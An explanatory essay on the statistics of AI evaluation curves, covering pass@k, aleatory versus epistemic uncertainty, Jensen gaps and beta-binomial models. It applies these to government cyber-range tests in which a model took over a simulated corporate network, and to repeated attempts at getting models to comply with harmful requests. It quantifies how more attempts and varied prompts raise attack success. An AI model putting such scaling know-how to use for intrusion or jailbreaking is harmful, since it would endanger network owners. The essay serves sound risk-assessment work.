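# Sampling randomness and uncertainty about the shape of AI success-versus-effort curves

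## Success-versus-effort curves and the sources of spread around them

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a task and score the result. A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so on hard tasks the same system with the same instructions may succeed once and fail the next time. It also tends to do better with more tries or longer runs. For this reason researchers plot the probability of success against effort, and people deciding whether to release a model, or how to defend a network against it, use these plots to estimate risk. The spread around the curve has several unrelated causes, and addressing one often does not reduce the spread from another.

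An *attempt* is one complete run of an AI system at a task, ending in success or failure. *Effort* is what someone puts into the task, measured in attempts, money, hours, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The *success rate*, p, is the long-run share of attempts that succeed when the system, method, and task stay fixed. *Elicitation* is how testers draw out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, budgets, extra training, and scaffolding (software that lets a model act over many steps). The *success-versus-effort curve* gives the probability of success as a function of effort.

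The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes two ways to use the same budget in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Serial effort is one long run in which the system explores and repairs its mistakes. Parallel effort is a batch of shorter runs, any one of which may succeed. If each parallel run has the same fixed chance of success, testers can calculate the curve using probability theory. They have no comparable formula for serial effort, so they have to measure success at each budget.

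### Many attempts at one task

Suppose the success rate on a task is p and stays at p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems. On three problems they print as examples, a single attempt succeeded 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. By the formula, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is nearly 100%, 84% and 5% respectively. With a hundred attempts, the chance on the hardest of the three rises to 39%.

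Testers can't observe p directly and have to work from counts. Chen and colleagues ran n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c successes and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no success. This estimator is right on average, whereas substituting the observed share c/n for p in the formula gives a biased estimate.

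The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that a failure has no consequences. These assumptions may not hold on a live network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm and lead the defenders to change passwords, making the next attempt harder. AISI's simulated networks have no penalty for setting off alerts, so repeated attempts are less risky there than on a live network.

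Someone or something must also recognise a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues had automatic tests for every program, and most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on them. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts and the tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, which kept only about a sixth of the gain. An attacker can easily tell whether a network break-in has succeeded, because they either have control of the machines or do not. Checking a novel chemical synthesis might take months in a laboratory.

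Finally, the formula applies to a single task. Pass@k over a set of tasks is the average of the individual tasks' pass@k values. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead overstates pass@k whenever the tasks' success rates differ.

### Ten runs at a simulated network attack

AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the whole attack. The model did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and completed 22 steps on average over all ten.

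Three successes in ten attempts give an observed success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate (6.7%) at which three or more successes in ten would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate (65.2%) at which three or fewer would. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula converts this interval into a range of 50% to almost 100% for the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts.

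More runs would narrow this range. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would put the rate between 21% and 40%, and 300 in 1,000 would put it between 27% and 33%. The outcome of the next attempt would still be uncertain, because even a tester who knew the rate was exactly 30% could only give that attempt a 30% chance of success.

### Five sources of spread

The randomness of the next run's outcome and the width of the interval are two sources of spread. Three others come from outside the ten runs.

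| Source of spread | What shrinks it | What leaves it untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance outcome of a run | A change to the system or the task that moves p towards 0 or 1 | More runs under the same conditions |
| Error from having few runs | More runs of the same set-up on the same task | More runs after a change of set-up, which start a new count |
| Variation between tasks | Sorting tasks by features that predict difficulty; for the error in an average, a larger sample of tasks | More runs on the tasks already in hand |
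| Untried elicitation methods | Trying them | More runs with the old method |
| Wrong functional form | Measurements at levels of effort where rival curves disagree | More runs at levels where they agree |

Risk analysts call uncertainty about the chance outcome of a run *aleatory*. They distinguish it from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more evidence could reduce. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates the difference with a detector. Tests can establish how often it gives false alarms, but whether it gives one today is still chance, and the main way to lessen the effect is to switch to a more reliable detector. Similarly, a network owner who faces an attack tonight with a 30% success rate can reduce the risk by closing the hole the attack uses, but not by studying the 30% further.

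Tasks really do differ, and more testing won't remove that variation. Better descriptions of the tasks can account for it, and a larger sample can give a more precise estimate of the average across tasks. AISI had two simulated networks at the time. The same model never finished the other one, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so it may not be weak at industrial systems. Two networks are too few to predict results on a third, and neither had active defenders.

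Untried methods raise a harder problem, because the existing data may contain no information about them. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where each label is a coin flip independent of J. At a second place, the label equals J. After a million observations from the first place, the uncertainty about the label at the second is still one full bit, but a single observation at the second place removes it. A tester who keeps repeating the same prompt is in the same position, with the old elicitation method as the first place and an untried one as the second.

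Real methods are less cleanly separated. A model that does well with a plain prompt will probably do well with a better one, so old runs carry some information about new methods. Young also treats the case of slight overlap, in which a small share η of the ordinary data comes from the informative place. The data then reduce the uncertainty, but hardly at all until there are roughly 1/η observations. If a system happens to find the better approach on its own in one run out of 200, ten runs will almost certainly miss it.

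Published error bars usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the shaded bands around each model's result come from 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and of the runs within them. These bands capture the error from few runs and from the choice of tasks, but they cannot show what a different method would have achieved. AISI states that its results understate what the models can do because it capped tokens at 2.5 million per task and used simple scaffolding.

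The last row of the table concerns the formula behind a fitted curve. To fit a curve and extend it beyond the measured points, an analyst has to assume a shape, such as a logistic curve, which levels off, or a power law, which need not level off within the range that matters. On "The Last Ones", the average number of completed steps was still rising when the budget ran out at 100 million tokens. A thousand more runs at that budget would estimate the average there more precisely but would not show what it would be at a billion tokens. A flat stretch can also mislead, since, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can flatten a curve that would otherwise have kept rising.

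### Why one attempt cannot reveal the split

Let Y be the result of one attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p itself be uncertain, either because the tester does not know it or because the task comes at random from a varied set. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y in two:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

Here E stands for the average over the possible values of p. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the part due to the chance outcome of the run, and Var(p) is the part due to not knowing which rate applies. Write m for the mean of p. Then E[p(1 − p)] equals m − E[p²], and Var(p) equals E[p²] − m². In the sum E[p²] cancels, which leaves

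Var(Y) = m(1 − m).

So the total depends on the mean of p and on nothing else. Three very different states of affairs with the same mean of 0.3 make this concrete:

| What the tester believes about p | E[p(1 − p)] | Var(p) | Total | Chance that two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 9% |
| 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 30% |

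All three rows of the table give a 30% chance of success on one attempt, so no single result can favour one over another. They differ on a second attempt at the same task. After one success, the forecast for the next attempt stays at 30% in the first row but rises to 43% in the second and 100% in the third. Two attempts both succeed with probability m² + Var(p), so agreement between attempts beyond what m² predicts measures the spread of p. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method. It had models predict pairs of answers to the same question, gave a model one answer while it predicted the other, and measured how much the prediction improved. If a model already has the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

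How much each term matters also depends on how many attempts the forecast covers. In the 3-of-10 example, if every rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally plausible beforehand, the mean of p is one third, E[p(1 − p)] is 0.205 and Var(p) is 0.017. Chance therefore makes up 92% of the variance of the next attempt, even though the interval for p is wide. For the share of successes in n further attempts, the variance is 0.205/n + 0.017. The two terms are equal at n = 12, and at a hundred attempts uncertainty about the rate accounts for about 89% of the variance. Two analysts with the same data can therefore rightly disagree about which uncertainty dominates if one is forecasting a single break-in and the other a campaign of a hundred, even before they consider untried methods.

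Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this decomposition to differences between models on standard benchmarks. His results show that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, can easily move variance from one term to the other. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and variation between runs dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. An older result from Chen and colleagues fits with this. One of their models did best at 0.2 with a single attempt per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred. That could not happen on a single task with a fixed success rate at each temperature, because the temperature with the highest p also gives the highest pass@k at every k. It happens over a set of problems because more randomness gives the model some chance on problems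 where it would otherwise fail every time.

### What "irreducible" takes as fixed

A success rate applies to a particular set of weights (the numbers that training has set inside the model), prompt, set of tools, temperature and task, and changing any of these defines a new rate. A few weeks after the 3-of-10 result, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later stage of the same model) of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network. These two counts alone do not prove that the rate rose. If the rate had been 45% both times, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

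Testers can also fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its supposedly random choices. If the simulated network responds identically each time, each attempt then has a success rate of 0 or 1. The 30% becomes the share of seeds that lead to success. The model hasn't changed, but the uncertainty that looked like chance now comes from not knowing which seeds those are.

Because of examples like this, many researchers think the two categories have no sharp border. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the categories are not absolute, because describing the data in more detail reduces the aleatoric part and increases the epistemic part, since a richer model needs more data to fit. The same happens in physics, where noise in one model can become structured variation in another that tracks more hidden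 variables (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). The chance term is itself uncertain. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building, where the wind is random but engineers know its statistics only from limited records. For the simulated attack, p(1 − p) ranges from 0.06 to 0.25 within the 95% interval.

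Researchers disagree about whether the error from a wrong functional form is aleatoric or epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model is a straight line, while others call it epistemic because a better formula would remove it. The post also cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across twelve methods, so in practice they measured much the same thing.

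That experiment is weaker evidence here than it looks, because its methods had to infer both quantities from a trained predictor, whereas people who test language models can run the same task again. Wang remarks that a language model can start afresh any number of times, while a human cannot forget a previous attempt and a doctor cannot undo a treatment. Once testers have specified what they hold fixed, they can measure the chance term as precisely as their budget allows.

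Modellers still have to choose what to hold fixed, and the best reply to the sceptics accepts this. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about structural engineering in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not. On their view, modellers use the label to indicate which uncertainties they intend to work on. Which uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on the purpose. Wang calls variation between runs reducible, because averaging removes it from a comparison of two models, and variation between questions irreducible. But for someone forecasting a single attack, variation between runs is the part that cannot be removed.

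Fields that study rare disasters have found the distinction worth considerable effort. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of a standard method for estimating earthquake hazard, describes a procedure that keeps randomness and uncertainty separate throughout and devotes much, if not most, of its effort to handling uncertainty. Some nuclear safety analysts are less strict about the distinction. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States cites the opinion that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't change the insights for a decision. The report sorts the same uncertainties in different ways to test whether those insights change.

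For AI misuse, how the sources of spread are sorted probably does matter. AISI capped each of the ten runs at 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would have brought further gains. An attacker has no reason to stop there, or to keep to AISI's prompts and tools. Someone forecasting what attackers will achieve should therefore treat prompts, tools and budgets as unknowns, and the interval from 7% to 65% does not include uncertainty about any of them.

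## Why a mean success rate gives the wrong answer for many attempts

Suppose a forecaster knows that an AI system succeeds on 5% of attempts on average, and wants to know how likely it is to succeed at least once in 20 attempts. If the success rate is exactly 5% on every task, the pass@k formula gives the right answer, 64%. The true chance is lower if the rate differs between tasks or the forecaster is unsure of it, and it can be as low as 5%.

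A mean success rate gives the wrong answer because the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^20, rises steeply with the success rate p and then flattens as success becomes nearly certain. Raising p from 0 to 5% adds 64 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds only 24 more. Two tasks with rates of 0 and 10% have the same mean rate as two tasks at 5%, but their chances of at least one success in 20 attempts are 0 and 88%, which average 44% rather than 64%.

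### Jensen's inequality

Mathematicians call a curve of this kind concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes above it. For a concave function f, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average:

E[f(p)] ≤ f(E[p]).

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published this result in 1906. To apply it to f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, take the second derivative, which is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2). For k of 2 or more this is negative wherever p is below 1, so f is concave and

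E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k.

The difference between the two sides is the *Jensen gap*. It is zero if p can take only one value, or if k = 1, because f is then a straight line. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which calls the gap the "correlation tax", proves that spreading the tasks' difficulty more widely around the same average can only widen the gap.

The algebra is the same whether E averages over a set of tasks or over a forecaster's beliefs about one task. For a varied set of tasks, 44% is the share the system would solve with 20 attempts at each. For a single task with an unknown success rate, it is the probability the forecaster should assign to at least one success in 20 attempts.

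### Three distributions with a mean of 5%

The table compares three distributions of p. The middle one is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a mean of α/(α + β), where the parameters α and β set its shape. Beta(0.5, 9.5) describes a set of mostly hard tasks, half with a success rate below 2.4% and a tenth with a rate above 13.6%.

| Distribution of p | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
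|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 19% | 44% | 71% | 90% |
| 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For the beta distribution, the chance that all k attempts fail is the product of k fractions, (β + i)/(α + β + i), with i running from 0 to k − 1. With 20 attempts, the product is 9.5/10 × 10.5/11 × … × 28.5/29, or 0.56. Each fraction is the chance that an attempt fails given that all the earlier ones failed. This chance rises from 95% on the first attempt to 98.3% on the twentieth, because repeated failures make it more likely that the task is hard. The formula with a fixed 5% success rate omits this effect and keeps the chance of failure at 95% for every attempt.

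The expected number of successes in 20 attempts is one in all three rows, because the expected count is linear in p. A mean rate is therefore enough to forecast the average number of successful attacks from a given number of attempts. But the successes cluster differently in each row. In the bottom row, there is a 5% chance of 20 successes and a 95% chance of none.

So two systems with the same mean can differ greatly at 20 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) expresses pass@k as a weighted average, over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1, of the share of tasks whose success rate is at least τ. The weight at each threshold is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). With one attempt, every threshold counts equally, and the result is the mean success rate. With 20 attempts, thresholds below 5% carry 64% of the weight, so the result depends mostly on how many tasks have small but nonzero success rates. As k grows, pass@k approaches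 the share of tasks with any chance of success, which is why the bottom row never changes.

A system with a lower mean can do better over many attempts. One that succeeds exactly 4% of the time on every task has a 56% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, compared with 44% for a system whose success rates follow Beta(0.5, 9.5), which has a mean of 5%. Training can cause similar reversals. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts, because success on the first attempt and success within 256 can move in opposite directions.

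Averaging also changes the shape of the curve. At a fixed 5%, the chance of complete failure halves with every 13.5 further attempts. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5) and with many attempts, it halves only when the number of attempts quadruples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this contrast in real results from small language models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially, as the formula for a fixed p implies. The averages mostly followed a much slower power law, because a few items with tiny success rates still failed after many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which complied with every request within the budget of attempts and so had no such items.

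### Approximating the gap from the variance

A forecaster who knows only the mean m and the variance of p can estimate the gap. Expanding f around m as a Taylor series and keeping the terms up to the square gives

f(p) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(p − m) + ½ f″(m)(p − m)².

The middle term disappears on averaging, because p − m averages to zero. Substituting the second derivative leaves

E[f(p)] ≈ 1 − (1 − m)^k − ½ k(k − 1)(1 − m)^(k − 2) Var(p).

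This estimate is exact for two attempts, where the gap equals Var(p). For 20 attempts and a mean success rate of 5%, the estimated gap is about 75 times the variance. If the forecaster knows the rate well, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the estimated gap is 0.75 percentage points, compared with an exact gap of 0.74 for a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

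The approximation is inaccurate when the uncertainty is large. Beta(0.5, 9.5) has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and at 20 attempts the formula gives a gap of 33 points when the true gap is 20. At 100 attempts it underestimates the gap, giving 14 points instead of 29. For the all-or-nothing distribution at 20 attempts, it gives an impossible probability of minus 294%. As a rough guide, k times the standard deviation should be well below 1. At 20 attempts, that product is 0.2 in the well-measured case, 1.3 for the beta distribution and 4.4 for the all-or-nothing one. Forecasts of misuse usually involve many attempts and a small, poorly known success rate, so the approximation is best used only to check whether the gap is negligible.

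### Steps that must all succeed

The error reverses when success requires several things to go right. Suppose an attack has two steps, each succeeding with the same unknown probability p. If p were known, the attack would succeed with probability p². Because p² curves upwards, Jensen's inequality applies in the opposite direction, and E[p²] exceeds (E[p])² by Var(p), as it did for two attempts that both succeed.

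If success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, squaring the mean gives a 0.25% chance of completing two steps, while the correct average is 0.68%. The correct average is 2.7 times the estimate from the mean for two steps, and this ratio rises to 11 for three steps and about 390 for five.

The same effect matters more in long chains of fairly easy steps. Suppose every step in a chain has the same failure probability, drawn once from Beta(0.5, 9.5), so that steps succeed 95% of the time on average. For a chain of 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated corporate attack, multiplying the averages gives 0.95^32, or 19%. The correct figure is 47%. Real steps differ in difficulty and do not all share one rate, so 47% is too high for a chain whose steps are only loosely related. But a forecaster who multiplies average step probabilities treats the steps as unrelated, which lowers the estimated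 risk.

Testers of AI agents meet the same curve when they measure reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, which is p^k. Substituting the observed share of successes for p makes this estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 5% and a tester makes 20 attempts, the estimated probability of two successes in a row averages 0.49%, almost double the true 0.25%. This excess is an error because the rate is fixed at 5% and only the measurement varies, whereas the 0.68% above is correct because the rate itself is uncertain.

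### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear analysts call this problem the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in 1981, in a paper on pitfalls in risk calculations. To assess the risk of a reactor, analysts list the combinations of failures that would damage its core, estimate how often each occurs, and add up the results. They usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from the pooled records of many similar pumps. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for every pump of the type, and multiplying the average rates underestimates the chance that two of them fail.

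*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses data from the 1981 paper in an example with two motor-operated valves side by side. The system fails only if neither valve opens, and each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Squaring that mean gives about 2.3 in a million, but the mean of the square is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also understates the variance by a factor of about 50, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

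Drouin and colleagues describe a simple remedy, in which analysts group all the components whose failure rates come from the same data and, in each trial of a simulation, draw one value for every component in the group. Drouin and colleagues also warn against dropping rare combinations too early. Analysts often discard combinations with frequencies below a cut-off such as one in a billion per year, and if they calculate those frequencies without the correlation, they can discard some that should be above the cut-off.

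The American industry standard has three grades of assessment. The lowest allows a point estimate, the middle one requires analysts to account for the correlation when it is significant, and the highest requires them to carry it through the full simulation. Drouin and colleagues remark that proving the correlation unimportant may take as much work as including it.

For a whole reactor, the correlation often has little effect. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the electricity industry's research institute, reports that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models, where most of the risk came from combinations of unlike components. The effect was significant for accidents in which several valves of one type rupture together. It also depends heavily on how uncertain the failure rate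 is. If the 95th percentile of the rate is three times the median, combinations of two correlated components can make up 18% of the total risk before the correlation raises that total by 10%. If it is ten times the median, they can make up only about 2%.

AI misuse forecasts are probably more like the valves than the whole reactor, because a forecast may cover one model and a few related steps, with estimated success rates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

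### Shared and fresh unknowns

The Jensen gap appears only when several attempts share the same unknown rate. Suppose that each attempt instead has its own rate, drawn independently from the same distribution with mean m. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the chance that all k attempts fail is

E[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)] = (1 − m)^k.

If each attempt draws its own rate independently, the formula with the mean rate m, (1 − m)^k, gives the exact chance that all k attempts fail, however widely the rates vary. If all k attempts share the same randomly drawn rate p, that chance is E[(1 − p)^k], which is larger. The same rule applies to steps. With a fresh draw for each step, two steps both succeed with probability m², and the excess of 0.43 percentage points disappears.

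A comparison with 20 attempts and rates of either 0 or 10% shows how much depends on the arrangement:

| How the attempts get their rates | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts at 0 and ten at 10% | 65% |
| A fresh coin flip between 0 and 10% for each attempt | 64% |
| One coin flip between 0 and 10% for all 20 attempts | 44% |

The top row is slightly better than a fixed 5% because the mix guarantees ten attempts at the higher rate. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves more generally that a population of different models, each making one attempt at the same problem, is at least as likely to produce a success as the same number of attempts at the average rate. Variation within a batch of attempts can therefore raise the chance of at least one success, while uncertainty common to the whole batch lowers it.

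Many attempts can share the same unknown for several reasons. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a fact or technique missing from one is missing from all. If a task depends on one skill the model lacks, every run stops at the same place. This may be what happened on AISI's "Cooling Tower" network, where Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer sections. Attempts on one target also face the same defence, so if the defenders have closed the relevant hole, the twentieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. When thousands of companies use the same software, attempts on all of them can depend on the same hole.

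Attempts with no physical connection can still share an unknown if the forecaster is unsure about something that affects them all. Consider 20 attacks on 20 unrelated networks. If the forecaster knows that the model's success rate averages 5% across such networks, each network's own rate is a separate unknown, and the chance of at least one success is 64%. Now suppose the average could be 2% or 8%, with equal probability, because nobody has tested the model on enough networks. The same average applies to all 20 attacks, so the chance falls to 57%. Attacking a different network each time removes the gap caused by differences between networks, but not the gap caused by uncertainty about the model's average success rate.

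The attacker's aim therefore matters. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts on a large pool of problems: staying with each problem until the system solves it, or moving on to the next problem after a single failure. They proved that moving on after every failure solves the most problems on average, whatever the distribution of difficulty. With Beta(0.5, 9.5), a system that always moves on needs an average of 20 attempts per success. If it stays with one randomly chosen problem, the average is infinite, because some problems have success rates very close to zero. By analogy, an attacker who would accept any victim gets close to the result for unknowns that are drawn afresh on each attempt, while one who wants a particular target is limited by that target's success rate.

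Attackers and testers can also vary their method so that their attempts depend less on the same unknown. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) compared repeating the same prompt with varying it, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a budget of 100 answers per problem. Injecting different instructions into the prompt raised the success rate within that budget by 6.7% to 9.6% on three benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Some of the gain may have come from better prompts raising the average rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of making attempts less dependent on a shared unknown.

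A single event can also link the outcomes of several attempts, even when the success rate is known exactly. For example, a power cut could end all 20 runs. Reactor analysts call such events common-cause failures and include them separately from uncertainty about the rate. Drouin and colleagues stress that accounting for one kind of link does not account for the other.

### Calculating first and averaging afterwards

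The correct procedure is to list the possible values of p with their probabilities, calculate the result for each value, and only then take the average. A rough version needs only three values. The ones below again have a mean of 5%:

| Possible rate | Probability | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 18% | 11 points |
| 5% | 0.2 | 64% | 13 points |
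| 17% | 0.2 | 98% | 20 points |

The contributions add up to 43% (before rounding), close to the 44% from the full beta distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution to test results and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it to predict, from far fewer attempts, what thousands would achieve.

For AISI's result of 3 successes in 10 attempts, treating every success rate as equally plausible beforehand gives a beta distribution with a mean of one third. Using that mean as the success rate for ten further attempts gives a 1.7% chance that all of them fail. Averaging the chance over the whole distribution gives 5.5%. The chance of at least one success falls only from 98% to 94%, but the chance that all ten fail, which is the outcome a defender hopes for, is about three times as high.

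A simulation should draw the success rate p once, run all the attempts with that value, and then repeat the whole process with a new draw. If it draws a new p for each attempt, it wrongly treats the uncertainty about p as independent across attempts and returns 64% where it should return 44%. Running more trials will not reveal the mistake, because the result will converge on 64%.

Correcting by rule of thumb instead of doing the full calculation isn't safe, because the two errors can act in opposite directions. Suppose an attack has two steps that share a success rate drawn from Beta(0.5, 9.5). For 20 attempts at the whole attack, using the mean rate gives a 4.9% chance of at least one success, about half the correct figure of 9.3%. For 1,000 attempts, it gives 92%, almost twice the correct figure of 49%.

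The averaging also requires the right formula for each possible rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the system reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after seeing it fail, or adapts its prompts to earlier refusals. For those methods, a forecaster would have to take a measured success-versus-effort curve for each possibility and average the curves at the chosen level of effort.

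## The view that a model of tasks and attempts captures most of the spread

The accuracy of an average over possible success rates depends on the distribution of those rates, which testers have to estimate from results. Several research groups run a system a few times on each of many tasks, fit a distribution of success rates to the counts, and predict what hundreds or thousands of attempts would achieve. They attribute the spread in the results to real differences between tasks and to chance in each run, and they model both with one short formula.

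The best argument for this approach is that anyone can check its forecasts by running more attempts. It also explains why average failure often falls as a power of the number of attempts in mathematics, programming and efforts to bypass models' safety training. It needs no guesses about untried methods when the question is what the same system would do with the same prompts and more attempts.

### The beta-binomial model

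The model makes two assumptions. Each task has its own success rate p, which comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The attempts at a task are independent, and each succeeds with probability p. The beta distribution has the density

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the number that makes the total probability one.

If a tester knew p, the chance of s successes in n attempts would be C(n, s) p^s (1 − p)^(n − s). Since p is unknown, the model weights this chance by the density of p and integrates over all values from 0 to 1. The powers of p and 1 − p combine, which gives the *beta-binomial* distribution:

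P(s successes in n) = C(n, s) B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β).

If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, ten attempts at a randomly chosen task have a 69% chance of producing no success and a 5% chance of producing three or more. If every task had a success rate of exactly 5%, these chances would be 60% and 1%. Variation between tasks makes both outcomes more common, and a tester can see the difference in the counts from a hundred tasks.

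To estimate α and β, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the counts observed on all the tasks and uses a computer to find the values that make the product largest. The ratio α/(α + β) is the average success rate, and the larger α + β is, the more tightly the tasks' success rates cluster around that average.

The model only works if the tester makes repeated attempts at each task. With one attempt each, Beta(0.5, 9.5) and Beta(5, 95) fit any set of results equally well, even though the second describes tasks with nearly equal success rates. Two attempts per task are enough in principle, but they provide little information at a mean rate of 5%. If the tester tried a hundred tasks twice each, the average number of tasks with two successes would be 0.7 under Beta(0.5, 9.5) and 0.25 if all the rates were equal. The tester needs more attempts per task when success is rarer.

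Once the tester has α and β, each task's own results refine the estimate for that task. After s successes in n attempts, the distribution for its success rate becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s), with mean (α + s)/(α + β + n). For Beta(0.5, 9.5) and ten attempts:

| Result on the task | Observed share | Estimated mean rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2.5% | 30% |
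| 1 of 10 | 10% | 7.5% | 66% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 17.5% | 93% |

Statisticians call this *partial pooling* because the estimate for each task lies between its observed success rate, which uses no pooling, and the 5% rate from pooling all the tasks. Here α + β is 10, which counts as much as ten earlier attempts at the average rate, so after ten real attempts the estimate is halfway between the two rates. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would be 28%, much closer to the observed 30%. Pooling helps most when there are few attempts, because an extreme result is then more likely to be partly luck. The 2.5% estimate for a task with no successes depends heavily on the assumed distribution near zero.

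### Why average failure falls as a power law

For a task drawn at random, the chance that k attempts all fail is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β). The gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, splits this into two factors:

1 − pass@k = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)].

Adding α to a large number x multiplies Γ(x) by roughly x^α. As k grows, the second factor therefore approaches k^(−α), which leaves

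1 − pass@k ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α).

For Beta(0.5, 9.5), the approximate failure rate after k attempts is 3.04 divided by the square root of k. At a thousand attempts this gives 9.6%, the same as the exact formula, but at 20 attempts it gives 68% instead of the true 56%. The system needs about 900 attempts per task to solve 90% of tasks and about 92,500 to solve 99%. If every task had a 5% success rate, it would need 45 and 90 attempts, respectively.

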